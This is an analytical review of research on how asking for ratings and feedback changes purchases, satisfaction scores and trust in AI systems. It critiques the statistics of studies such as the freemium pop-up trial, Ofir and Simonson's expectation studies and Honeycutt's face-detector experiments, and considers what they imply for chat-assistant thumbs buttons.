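The researchers first ran a short trial with 4,102 new users in the United States. After about a week, 97 of the 2,038 users assigned to the pop-up had bought a paid plan (4.8%), compared with 76 of the 2,064 in the control group (3.7%). INSEAD Knowledge's *Online Feedback Requests Are Effective, Even if Ignored*, written by members of the team, presents this as a 29.3% higher conversion rate. It does not mention the *p*-value of 0.086, which means the difference could fairly plausibly be due to chance.

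In the second, much larger trial, the researchers randomly assigned 91,424 new users around the world over 70 days, 45,430 to the pop-up and 45,994 to the control group. They then checked who had a paid plan 30, 60 and 90 days after the pop-up appeared or, for the control group, would have appeared.

Some users bought a plan before reaching that date. A request couldn't have affected those purchases, so the researchers removed these users from both groups. They made up 7.0% of the pop-up group and 7.1% of the control group, and removing them left 42,258 and 42,737 users.

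| Days after the request | Paid plan, control group | Paid plan, pop-up group | Difference in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.79% | 12.25% | 0.46 | 0.041 |
| 60 | 12.27% | 12.79% | 0.52 | 0.022 |
| 90 | 13.28% | 13.84% | 0.56 | 0.016 |

At 30 days, the company had gained about one extra subscriber for every 220 users who saw the request. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.89 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to nothing or nearly double the estimate. The gap between the groups widened slightly over time, which suggests that the pop-up didn't merely hurry people who were going to pay anyway. If it had, the control group should have caught up. Each of the three rows counts the same users again, along with any new subscribers, so the rows are not independent confirmations.

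The *p*-values are only slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05. Removing the early converters was justified, since the same rule applied to both groups and concerned events before the request, but it also strengthened the result. With those users included, 18.4% of the pop-up group and 18.0% of the control group had a paid plan at 30 days, and the *p*-value rises to about 0.19. Most of that change is expected from adding 6,429 people whom the pop-up could not have influenced. Still, the result needs to be replicated because it is so sensitive to a small exclusion.

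Converted as in the previous section, the 30-day result is a *d* of about 0.024. That is less than half of 0.06, the smallest of the five meta-analytic averages, and even the top of its 95% interval, about 0.046, is below 0.06. The short trial had given a *d* of 0.15, almost the same as the average of 0.16 that Wilding and colleagues found for satisfaction questions. The 30-day estimate came from about twenty times as many users and was a sixth of that size. Other small field experiments may have overestimated the effect in the same way.

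### What the people who clicked "no thanks" can show

Of the users who saw the pop-up, 81.6% declined to give a rating. After 30 days, 12.28% of those who declined had a paid plan, compared with 12.12% of those who gave a rating and 11.79% of the control group. INSEAD Knowledge calls this a "No Thanks Effect" and suggests that seeing a request may have as strong an effect as answering it.

The experiment doesn't establish that. Chance decided who saw the pop-up (*A*), but users decided whether to answer (*R*). A fair comparison would set the decliners against control-group users who would also have declined, but nobody knows who those users are. The researchers instead compared the decliners with the whole control group, which includes people who would have answered.

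The conclusion could change if users inclined to answer and users inclined to decline differed even slightly in how likely they were to subscribe without a request. Suppose 9% of those inclined to answer would have subscribed. For the control group to average 11.79%, about 12.4% of those inclined to decline must have subscribed. The pop-up would then have lowered the subscription rate among decliners from 12.4% to 12.3% and raised it among answerers from 9% to 12.1%. These base rates are invented, but they fit the published results as well as the "No Thanks Effect" does.

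The researchers repeated the analysis with the groups balanced by country and got a similar estimate. Country and language were the only characteristics they had for each user, and the two overlapped heavily, so they could not check for most of the differences that matter. Among the people who answered, the 1,380 who wrote a comment gave lower ratings than those who left only stars (4.53 against 4.67) and seemed somewhat less likely to subscribe. The overall difference of 0.46 percentage points remains valid because it compares everyone assigned to the pop-up with everyone assigned to the control group, after removing early converters from both groups by the same rule.

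### A question, a reminder or a sign that the company cares

The researchers favor the explanation that the request brought users' attitudes to mind. Among users who gave a rating, 91.1% gave four or five stars, so most of those attitudes would have been positive. But a pop-up can also remind people of the service, as an advertisement does, or signal that the company cares what they think. INSEAD Knowledge also mentions this last possibility and says the team did not investigate why the request worked.

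Queirós de Almeida came close to testing the effect of showing customers that their feedback is valued without asking them a question. Of the 1,342 customers who had answered the energy company's survey, he randomly assigned half to receive no reply and the rest to receive a thank-you by email or phone. Over the next year, customers who got a thank-you were less likely to leave. Those thanked by phone bought more additional services and were more profitable than those thanked by email. He concludes that customers respond to signs that a company values their feedback. Because he randomized the thank-you after people had answered, selection is less of a problem here than in his other comparisons. But the thank-you may have worked partly as a reminder, which is harder to overlook in a phone call than in an email.

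To separate the explanations, a company could randomly assign users to four groups at the same point in their use of the service. One group would see no pop-up, and the others would see a neutral notice about the service, a message that the company wants to know when things go wrong (with nothing to answer), or a bare request for a star rating. Comparing the neutral notice with no pop-up would measure the effect of a reminder. Comparing the message with the neutral notice would measure the effect of signaling that the company cares, and comparing the rating request with the neutral notice would measure the effect of being asked a question. The last comparison would be imperfect, since asking for a rating also implies some interest in the answer.

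Unhappy users would provide another test, because a survey that brings their attitudes to mind should make them less likely to pay, while one they take as a sign of concern might win some of them back. Queirós de Almeida describes a 2004 study of car-service customers by Dholakia and others in which even dissatisfied survey participants later bought more than customers who had received no survey. The second explanation fits that result better, although the comparison left out dissatisfied customers who were unwilling to answer a survey. A company could avoid this by grouping users according to problems recorded before the request, such as failed payments or error messages.

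A company may also gain from asking because it learns from the answers and improves. *Call me maybe* (Kaul, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 274 small businesses in Rwanda. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *What happens when you actually listen customers*, seeking feedback from a few customers and acting on it raised monthly revenue by 62%, and the benefits reached beyond the customers who gave it. The freemium experiment excludes this kind of gain, because both groups used the same website and any improvement would have helped both.

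### Requests that delay or reduce purchases

Some surveys have been followed by less business, at least for a while. Dholakia, Singh and Westbrook (2010), in *Understanding the effects of post service experience surveys on delay and acceleration*, studied a chain that offers quick oil changes. Rice Business' *Customer Satisfaction Surveys Can Change What You Buy Next* reports that the sample included 5,225 customers who completed a survey and 6,148 whom the company had not invited. Survey participants waited longer before their next visit, then returned sooner for later visits.

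The researchers attribute the delay to what customers inferred from the survey. In a related laboratory experiment, people who completed a survey remembered more parts of the service and judged it more thorough. A driver who believes the mechanic did a thorough job may feel able to wait longer before going back. The comparison again leaves out people who ignored the survey, but this pattern is hard to explain by selection, since customers who already liked the chain more should have returned sooner every time. A company could have concluded that surveys drive customers away or that they bring customers back, depending on whether it measured only the next visit or only later ones.

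Dholakia and colleagues warn companies against surveying people too often, and Flynn, Salisbury and Seiders (2017) provide some support for the warning in *Tell us again, how satisfied are you?* They analyzed purchases by car-service customers who received repeated surveys. After a survey, customers tended to spend more on their next visit but took longer to return. The more often the company surveyed them, the less their spending increased and the longer they took to return.

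None of these studies randomized a rating pop-up inside a product and found a drop in use. That is only weak evidence that pop-ups are harmless, because researchers usually need a company's permission to run and publish such a test. The freemium company invited the team to run the large trial after the short one produced a commercially attractive result, and it might have been less interested in a follow-up if the short trial had shown a loss. Software companies can routinely test their own pop-ups but have little reason to publish the results.

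The freemium study also measured only paid subscriptions. The researchers did not report how often people visited the site after closing the pop-up, or how many abandoned their shops. If the request persuaded a few users to pay but drove away a larger number of annoyed free users, the published figures would still show a success.

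## How expecting a rating question, and how it is put, change the rating

Asking for a rating can also distort the rating. People who expect the question may notice different things while using a product, and the form of the question can change the score they give for the same experience.

### Knowing in advance

*In search of negative customer feedback* (Ofir and Simonson, 2001) compared customers who were told beforehand that they would have to evaluate a service with customers who were not told until it was over. One of its studies involved 100 customers of a software-service center. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble*, customers who had been told beforehand gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.7 out of 5, and those who had not gave 4.2. With so few customers, the half-point gap is uncertain. If the two groups were equal in size and individual ratings had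 a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.1 to 0.9.

According to Daily Research News' *AMA Awards Survey Bias Research* (2002), viewers who learned before watching a television program that they would evaluate it judged it more negatively than viewers who learned this afterward. Both groups knew about the task when they answered, so the warning probably changed how people watched and not just how they filled in the form.

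Ofir and Simonson ran about 20 such studies, in settings that included supermarkets, museums and college courses. In nearly 90% of them, participants who were warned to expect a rating question gave lower ratings. If warnings had no effect, at least 18 of 20 studies would show lower ratings only about once in 5,000 tries, assuming no studies went unreported. The warning also made people less willing to buy the service or recommend it. It lowered ratings of both good and bad services, even when the researchers told people to consider the positives as well as the negatives.

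### Why a warning makes people harsher

Ofir and Simonson considered three explanations. Under "vigilant processing", people who expect to evaluate something pay closer attention to all of it, so their ratings may be lower because they are better informed. Under "role expectation", people think a good evaluator is supposed to criticize. Under "negativity enhancement", people look for details that will help them judge, and faults stand out because most customers expect decent service.

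The evidence was clearest against the vigilance explanation. In *Don't tip your hand when doing satisfaction surveys*, published in Quirk's, Ofir explains that warned customers did not report the details of a product more accurately. They were about as dissatisfied as customers told to look only for faults. Ofir and Simonson chose negativity enhancement as the explanation partly because the bias did not appear among people who started with low expectations. Someone who expects bad service has no reason to find a fault striking, but would presumably still feel obliged to criticize if they thought that was an evaluator's job.

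In later work, Ofir, Simonson and Yoon (2007) returned to the evaluator's role. *Customer Compliance with Presumed Market Research Goals* found that people who knew an evaluation was coming tended to believe its purpose was to identify things that needed improvement, and then deliberately looked for faults. They took in the same information about the service as everyone else. The effect was much weaker when people had another mental task to do at the same time (cognitive load).

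People may criticize because they think the company wants criticism, but the 2001 instruction to consider positives did not remove the bias. Ofir, Simonson and Yoon (2009), in *The robustness of the effects of consumers' participation in market research*, also failed to remove it by prompting people to think either about how the task might affect their ratings or about what their feedback would do to the business.

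The 2009 field studies took place in Israel, Korea and the United States. The lower opinions lasted beyond the period right after the service, and the effect disappeared when cognitive load kept people from gathering evidence of faults. The researchers concluded that people's views of the service had really changed. If so, warning customers that they will be asked for a rating harms the company as well as its data, because some leave with a worse opinion than they would otherwise have had. The effect recurred across countries and settings, but Ofir and Simonson took part in all of this research, so the studies are not independent replications.

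### Asking people what they expect

A company can also ask customers what they expect before the experience begins. Ofir and Simonson (2007), in *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience*, asked shoppers entering a supermarket what they expected from the visit, then asked them to rate it on the way out. These shoppers gave lower ratings than a control group who had answered no questions on entry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect* notes that the result was the same whether the questions were about overall satisfaction or something specific, such as staff politeness.

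Snyder (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study that combined a forecast with a warning. The participants represented companies that had called a computer firm for technical service. Some heard that they would later answer questions about the technician, some stated what they expected (such as how long they would wait), some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who did both were the most negative. (This may be the same experiment as the one at the software-service center.)

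Ofir and Simonson rejected the explanation that stating an expectation sets a standard the service then fails to meet, along with several other explanations, because it did not fit the pattern of their results. However, one experiment showed that an earlier question can set a standard. Shoppers first rated a highly regarded company, a poorly regarded company or the supermarket itself, and those who had rated the poorly regarded company later gave the supermarket the best marks. But low expectations did not protect the store from lower ratings, although the 2001 results suggest they would. Snyder reports that the researchers deliberately chose a supermarket known for poor service, and shoppers who stated their expectations still rated it lower.

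They found the same pattern in a study that involved no shopping. Participants in Israel read an invented newspaper review of a new pharmacy, then had four minutes to list the features they remembered and mark each as positive or negative. People who had stated their expectations before reading judged the same features more negatively, including the store's cleanliness.

The last experiment in the 2007 paper is the most relevant to rating requests. On entering a store, some shoppers stated what they expected from their next visit, while others rated the store's past performance. The two groups' answers were indistinguishable, but after shopping, those who had stated expectations tended to rate the store lower than they had on entry, and those who had rated past visits tended to rate it higher. A request to rate a finished conversation is a question about the past, so it may not lower ratings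 the way a question about the future does.

Other research on expectations has produced different results. *When Do Customers Get What They Expect* explains that high expectations can raise satisfaction through a placebo effect, even though they are harder to meet. In *Anticipating One's Troubles*, Golub, Gilbert and Wilson found in three studies that people's earlier expectations had no measurable influence on how they felt after an event. Both works concern whether people expected something good or bad, whereas Ofir and Simonson varied whether people were asked to state their expectations, so neither is a failed replication of their work.

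### Rating the parts as well as the whole

Many surveys ask for an overall rating and then for ratings of particular aspects, such as accuracy or speed. Ten preregistered experiments in volume 51 of the *Journal of Consumer Research* tested whether the extra questions change the overall rating. In the first two, about 2,000 people imagined a restaurant meal or an Airbnb stay. Half gave only an overall rating from one to five stars, and the other half also rated aspects such as food and service, or cleanliness and location. The extra questions raised the overall rating of a poor experience by about 0.3 stars but did not significantly change the rating of a good one.

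The effect was smaller when people judged something that had happened to them. Among 1,944 people who recalled a flawed restaurant meal or taxi-app ride, the average rating rose from 2.69 to 2.85. People who looked at four paintings, three mediocre and one bad, gave an average rating of 3.43 if they also rated qualities such as originality, and 3.24 if they did not.

Rating several aspects might remind people of what went well, or people might want to be honest without being harsh, so that once they have given the food one star, they feel free to give the restaurant a higher overall rating. To test these explanations, the researchers asked some participants only about the worst aspects and others only about the best. The table shows the results from the experiments that used imagined experiences and five-star scales.

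| What people answered besides the overall rating | Change in the overall rating of a poor experience, in stars |
|---|---|
| Questions about all the main aspects | +0.18 to +0.36 in six experiments |
| Questions about the worst aspects only | +0.26 and +0.57 |
| Questions about the best aspects only | −0.06 and +0.22 |
| A request for a written review | −0.25 |

Letting people criticize the worst aspects raised the overall rating both times, as the second explanation predicts. Asking about the best aspects had a clear effect only once, and made almost no difference (0.03 stars) in a further experiment with a ten-star scale. *Why Unhappy Customers Are Unlikely to Share Their Opinions with Brands* also supports the idea that people hold back. It gives a dislike of criticizing others directly as one reason unhappy customers keep quiet.

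The tenth experiment tested whether an overall rating was more informative when given alone or with ratings of several aspects. People who also rated aspects of a poor restaurant gave it 3.43 stars out of ten overall, compared with 2.70 from people who gave only one rating. The two groups were about equally unlikely to say they would go there or recommend it (1.70 and 1.71 on a nine-point scale). The correlation between the overall rating and these intentions was 0.67 with a single rating and 0.56 with the extra questions, so the share of the variation in intentions that the rating accounted for (the squared correlation) fell from 45% to 31%. This is good evidence that the extra questions changed how people used the scale more than what they thought of the restaurant, though the restaurant was imaginary and nobody had to act on an intention.

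Three other experiments by the same researchers found no significant effect. One was probably too small. The other two asked people to recall any past experience, and most recalled good ones, which the effect should not change. A 2020 study by Schneider and others found the opposite effect. Participants watched a video of stick figures killing one another and gave it a lower overall rating after scoring its visual effects, animation and story than after scoring three of its strengths. The likely reason is that nobody had been thinking about the story until they were asked about it, whereas restaurant customers notice a rude waiter without being asked.

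Both cases can arise with an AI assistant. A user who has just spotted an invented citation already knows accuracy was the problem, so a separate question about accuracy might raise her overall score. A user who asked for a recipe may not have considered whether the answer cited its sources, and a question about sources could lower his score by pointing out a fault.

The order of the questions doesn't seem to matter much. The overall rating rose whether it appeared above or below the specific ones, and even when people only knew that specific questions would follow on another page. But leaving out a question that people want to answer can distort their answers to the others. Gal and Rucker showed in 2011 that diners who had good food and bad service rated the food lower if they couldn't rate the service. By the same logic, users who are asked only whether an answer was accurate may rate its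 accuracy lower because it took too long.

Telling people to compare options can also change their judgment. Snyder describes work by Simonson and Dholakia in which shoppers who were told to compare products became unusually cautious, apparently because they suspected a trick. Users asked to compare two chatbot answers side by side might therefore favor the one that looks safer.

### Giving reasons

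A follow-up box after a thumbs-down asks users to explain a judgment they may have made on instinct. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the rankings of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler argue that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit the list.

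Experts arguably have no special authority over which jam a student should like. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and others used the participants' own later opinions as the standard instead. Students who explained their preferences before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later than those who hadn't.

In ChatGPT and similar products, the follow-up question appears after the user has pressed the rating button, so it can't change that rating. It could still change the user's opinion of the assistant, and therefore the next rating. Someone who disliked an answer for reasons she can't name may pick "inaccurate" because it is on the menu, and later remember the answer as inaccurate.

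A thumbs-down menu shouldn't inflate ratings the way separate questions about each aspect do. Users see the menu only after giving the whole answer a thumbs-down, so they can't use it to criticize one fault and still rate the answer well overall. A text box shown alongside the rating might lower ratings. In the Airbnb experiment in the table, people who had to write a review gave a poor stay 0.25 stars less than people who only had to rate it. But 8.2% of the people assigned to write a review dropped out, compared with 2.1% of those assigned only to rate, and this difference could account for the lower ratings.

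### An assistant that asks after every tenth session

Suppose an assistant asks for a score from 1 to 5 after every tenth session. New users don't expect the first request, but by the fourth, regular users have learned that they will be asked every so often, even if they don't count their sessions. Suppose also that the assistant's quality never changes, and that users who don't expect the question rate the assistant 4.2 on average.

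If expecting the question had the same effect as in the software-service study, the average rating would drop to 3.7 as users came to expect it. The company would see satisfaction fall between the tenth session and the fortieth, and might blame a model update released in the meantime or conclude that people tire of the product.

The drop would probably be smaller than half a point. Ofir and Simonson told customers about a specific evaluation just before the service began, whereas a regular user only vaguely expects a request. Cognitive load should also weaken the effect in many sessions. A programmer absorbed in a difficult bug has little attention left for judging the assistant, while someone idly asking for dinner ideas has plenty. Expecting the question would then lower ratings more for easy tasks than for hard ones, and the company could wrongly conclude that its assistant had become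 worse at easy tasks.

Other results predict higher ratings. The assistant asks about sessions that have ended, and the supermarket shoppers who rated past visits tended to give higher ratings afterward. If the assistant also asks about accuracy and speed, the overall score for a poor session might rise by 0.3. If one session in five is poor, the average would rise by only 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2), but the inflated scores would be for the sessions that the company most needs to find.

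The software-service study is the closest match to an AI assistant because its customers wanted help with a computer problem, although a person provided it. Users may feel less need to be kind to a program than to a technician, which would weaken the effects that make ratings kinder. The pharmacy experiment is among the least similar because its participants judged a shop they had only read about. The supermarket forecasts are also a poor match unless the assistant asks users what they expect from a session before it starts.

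In MIT Sloan Management Review, the market researcher T.R. Rao suggests limiting the bias from expecting a question by surveying new people each time or by watching trends instead of absolute levels. Watching trends would not help here, because the share of users who expect the question grows over time, which creates its own trend. The company could instead give each session a 10% chance of ending with a request. Users would get as many requests on average but could no longer predict which sessions they would be asked to rate.

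## How giving feedback changes trust in an AI system

Most raters in the studies so far were judging shops, restaurants or human technicians. In a smaller set of experiments, people gave feedback to something they believed was an AI system. Some measured whether giving feedback changed people's trust in the system, and others measured whether people behaved differently once they knew their responses would train it.

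### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 online workers review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had marked human faces with boxes by hand, but presented the boxes as the work of an AI system. They deliberately put errors in 18 of the images, either by boxing something that wasn't a face or by leaving a face without a box.

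About half the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time for a fake update. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In both groups, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 80% to 90%, some saw it fall by the same steps, and some saw it stay at 80%.

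Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round and at the end rated their agreement with statements such as "The system performs reliably." Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust if the system improved and lower it if the system didn't, because studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader who considers their input and lose trust in one who ignores it.

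Making corrections accounted for 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. With two groups of equal size, a share of variation *η*² converts to a standardized mean difference as follows:

*d* = 2 × √(*η*² / (1 − *η*²))

This gives a *d* of about 0.4 for perceived accuracy and 0.45 for trust, with a 95% confidence interval for trust from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Both estimates are larger than any of the five meta-analytic averages for the effect of questions on behavior. But the studies in those reviews mostly measured what people did, and an opinion stated a few minutes later is probably easier to shift than a purchase or a blood donation.

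The researchers suggest that corrections made the errors more memorable because fixing a mistake took more time and attention than agreeing with the system. People who made corrections may also have resented the extra work.

Participants in the comparison group also gave a verdict on every image, much as a user does with a thumbs button, so the experiment compared laborious feedback with quick feedback. Without a group that gave no feedback, it could not show whether rating 90 answers with a thumbs button lowers trust. The two groups also differed in what they believed would happen to their responses, so either the corrections or the promise of an update could have caused the loss of trust.

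### Separating corrections from the promise of an update

In July 2026 the same team published *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, an extension with three experiments. The first had 107 participants and used the face detector again, with its accuracy held constant at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes, and others only marked images as right or wrong. Within each group, some believed the system was updating from their responses and others did not.

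Telling participants that the system would be updated made no detectable difference to perceived accuracy, perceived change or trust, but they only partly believed it. Those told that the system was learning gave an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale for agreement that it used their feedback correctly.

Making corrections had a weaker effect than in 2020. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over the three rounds (*η*² = 0.037, or a *d* of about 0.4), but they did not differ significantly in trust. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.050 for perceived accuracy and treats it as not significant, though the *F* statistic reported with it implies about 0.057. Honeycutt and colleagues still write in their abstract that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which describes the 2020 results better than these.

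The two face-detector experiments therefore agree less than they seem to. In 2020, making corrections affected perceived accuracy and trust but not the perceived change over time. In 2026 it clearly affected only the perceived change. The second experiment is also not an independent replication, because two of its four groups consist of participants from the first. (This reuse doesn't favor either kind of feedback, since each kind has one old group and one new one.)

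The other two experiments used text instead of faces. A simple classifier labeled passages from textbooks as history or computer science and displayed the five words that contributed most to each decision. The researchers sabotaged it by reversing the weights of three words, including "hardware", so that it treated them as signs of history. One group reviewed the output for what they thought was quality control. A second group corrected wrong labels, and a third also edited the list of important words. The last two groups believed that the system was learning from them.

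Neither text experiment found that feedback lowered trust or perceived accuracy. The first recruited online workers and the second recruited university students, and the order of the passages varied between participants.

| Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment | Participants | Kinds of feedback compared | Effect on perceived accuracy | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Correcting boxes; marking right or wrong | Lower with corrections (*η*² = 0.035) | Lower with corrections (*η*² = 0.049) |
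| Faces, 2026 | 107 | The same, with or without a promised update | Not significant (*p* = 0.050) | Not significant |
| Text, online workers, 2026 | 144 | Review only; correcting labels; also editing words | Not significant (*p* = 0.39) | Not significant (*p* = 0.43) |
| Text, students, 2026 | 94 | The same | Not significant (*p* = 0.42) | Not significant (*p* = 0.23) |

### Whether subjectivity explains the difference

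Honeycutt and colleagues propose that how giving feedback affects trust depends on whether the task has a right answer. A region of a photograph either contains a face or doesn't, so the person giving feedback is correcting the system's errors. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own judgment.

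The idea is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The text classifier listed words to explain its decisions, while the face detector gave no explanation, and people may forgive a mistake more readily when they can see how it happened. The text task also had fewer items, 45 passages instead of 90 images, but each took longer to judge. Participants spent an average of 19 minutes on the first text experiment and 24 on the second, compared with 11 on the 2026 face experiment. Errors in the text may also have been harder to notice. Part of the text feedback was objective, since every passage came from one of the two kinds of textbook. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly and that the explanations may have contributed.

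Changes in opinion over the three rounds also fit the theory poorly. In the 2026 face experiment, participants thought the system was getting less accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In both text experiments, participants thought it was getting more accurate, although it wasn't. The researchers attribute the rise in perceived accuracy to people adjusting their own ideas to match the system's. But the rise also occurred among participants who reviewed the output without teaching the system anything, so giving subjective feedback can't be the whole cause, and reading the classifier's reasons may have been enough.

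The text experiments may also have been too small to detect a loss of trust. If the three groups in each were equal in size, they had about 48 people each in the first experiment and 31 in the second. If editing words lowered trust by a *d* of 0.45, as correcting boxes did in 2020, a comparison of two groups would reach significance about 60% of the time in the first experiment and a little over 40% in the second. Both experiments would miss the effect nearly a quarter of the time. A significant result for faces and a non-significant one for text therefore do not establish that the two tasks differ, especially as the later face experiment also found no significant loss of trust.

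A better test would keep the task and the explanations the same and change only the feedback users are asked to give. For example, users of a chat assistant could all read the same summary of an article, with some asked to correct its factual errors and others asked to change its tone to suit their taste. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, only the first group should end up with a lower opinion of the assistant.

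### Why control can make people more accepting

Other research has found that people like systems they can influence. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whom Honeycutt and colleagues cite, found in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when using it would still improve their results. In 2018 they found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

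This does not contradict the 2020 result, because being willing to use a system is different from believing it is accurate. Someone who corrects a forecast may notice its faults more and still prefer to use it because she can fix them. People who adjust a forecast also benefit from a better forecast, whereas the participants who redrew boxes around strangers' faces had no use for the boxes.

Giving users control can change their opinions of a system even when its output stays the same. In a 2015 study by Parra and Brusilovsky, people who could adjust the weights of a recommendation system judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. In many other studies, users' feedback improved the system, so they may have approved of it because the results were better, not because they enjoyed being in control. Honeycutt and colleagues avoided this problem by using fake systems, which made the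 experience less realistic.

Rating a chatbot's answer gives a user very little control of this kind. A user who types "make it shorter" gets a shorter answer within seconds, but one who presses thumbs-down usually can't tell whether anything has changed, and any effect on a future model may be months away. Research on interactive systems by Stumpf and others suggests that users become more frustrated when their feedback has no visible effect than when they can't give any. Dietvorst's findings therefore support letting users edit answers more strongly than they support asking for more ratings.

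### Choosing differently to train an AI

People may also change their responses to teach an AI something. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment on fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

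In the first experiment, 213 participants each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam in every round. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, than the 103 who were not told about the training. The reported statistics correspond to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.36.

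Participants may have been acting in their own interest, since a fairer AI would pay them more in the later session. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told some participants that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training an AI for themselves, and both did so more often than the control group (*d* of about 0.6 to 0.7). Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make an AI fair even for strangers.

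Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. They received 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, or less than a cent on average. People might be less principled with more money at stake. The webcam picture may also have made participants feel watched, so some of the effect could have come from being observed rather than from training an AI.

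The participants treated human and AI proposers alike, which is some evidence that people are not harsher toward a machine. But both kinds of proposer appeared only as anonymous icons, and several earlier studies with more lifelike partners found a difference.

The same team's 2024 paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reports five experiments with the same basic result. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university. Treiman and colleagues also invited people back to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept rejecting unfair offers more often, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If ratings work the same way, a company that stopped training on them and told its users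 so would not immediately get their ordinary opinions.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had participants train an AI that would now respond to offers, including offers that some participants would make themselves in a later session. A calculating participant should have accepted every low offer, both to collect the money and to train the AI to accept her own low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign that people training an AI follow their intuitions about fairness more than a plan.

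Participants in the 2023 experiments didn't know how the AI would use their choices. It might have learned to imitate them, to maximize its own winnings or to make fair offers. Users of commercial assistants are in much the same position. Google and OpenAI disclose what may happen to a rated conversation, but not what a model would learn from one thumbs-down.

### Steering a recommendation system

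Like and dislike buttons are closer to ratings than the ultimatum game, which measures choices about money. People who use the buttons often have a theory about how they work. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 users of services such as YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. Some said they pressed "like" or "dislike" to influence what they would see next. Others avoided actions that might affect their recommendations, such as a person without a cat who avoided searching for cat food for a friend. A few pressed the buttons out of habit, without thinking about the consequences. The researchers recruited on Reddit, whose users are probably more aware of algorithms than most people, and the interviews can't show how common these behaviors are.

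In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested such behavior experimentally with a music player they built. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart songs in two five-minute sessions, and the researchers analyzed data from 657 participants. The player chose songs at random, so nothing participants did affected which songs came next.

Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes. They told another group that it would pay more attention to how long people listened, and gave a third group no information. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, with the third in between. The songs came from the same pool and the buttons worked the same way. A company could therefore nearly double or nearly halve the use of its buttons by rewriting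 its explanation of how they work, without changing its recommendations.

The researchers also varied what participants expected in return. At the start, they told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. These participants seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster. Expecting recommendations increased likes and dislikes by 4.7 among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week and by 1.5 among the rest, which is consistent with frequent users caring more about good recommendations.

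Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, because their behavior also changed in ways the instructions never mentioned. Participants expecting recommendations clicked more on other controls, such as pause and rewind. Those told that listening time mattered pressed "like" and "dislike" less than the group given no information. This second point is weaker, because a participant trying to please the experimenters could easily infer that if listening time counts for more, the buttons count for less.

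If people were steering the algorithm by adapting their behavior to get better recommendations, information about how it works should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that participants already believed that likes matter most, and so pressed the buttons more whenever they had something to gain. Habits from other music services could also explain why people who expected no recommendations still responded to the information. The motive makes little difference to someone analyzing the likes, because in either case the count reflected the instructions as well as the music.

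Cen and colleagues found that people give more feedback when they will benefit personally, while Treiman and colleagues found that people trained an AI for strangers as readily as for themselves. Treiman's participants had to respond to every offer in an ultimatum game, so only the content of their responses could change, whereas users of Cen's music player could choose how much feedback to give. A desire to help others may be enough to change how someone answers when asked, but not to make them press a button unprompted. That would fit the very low use of thumbs buttons in AI assistants, where any improvement from a rating mostly benefits other users later.

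### From the laboratory to a chat assistant

None of these experiments took place in a commercial chat assistant or coding agent, and none randomly showed a rating request to only some users. Honeycutt and colleagues required feedback on every item, whereas almost all feedback in commercial products is optional. In 2026 they still listed comparing mandatory with optional feedback, and testing under more realistic conditions, as future work. The freemium website's pop-up trial remains the closest randomized evidence on a rating request inside a product, but it did not involve an AI assistant or measure trust.

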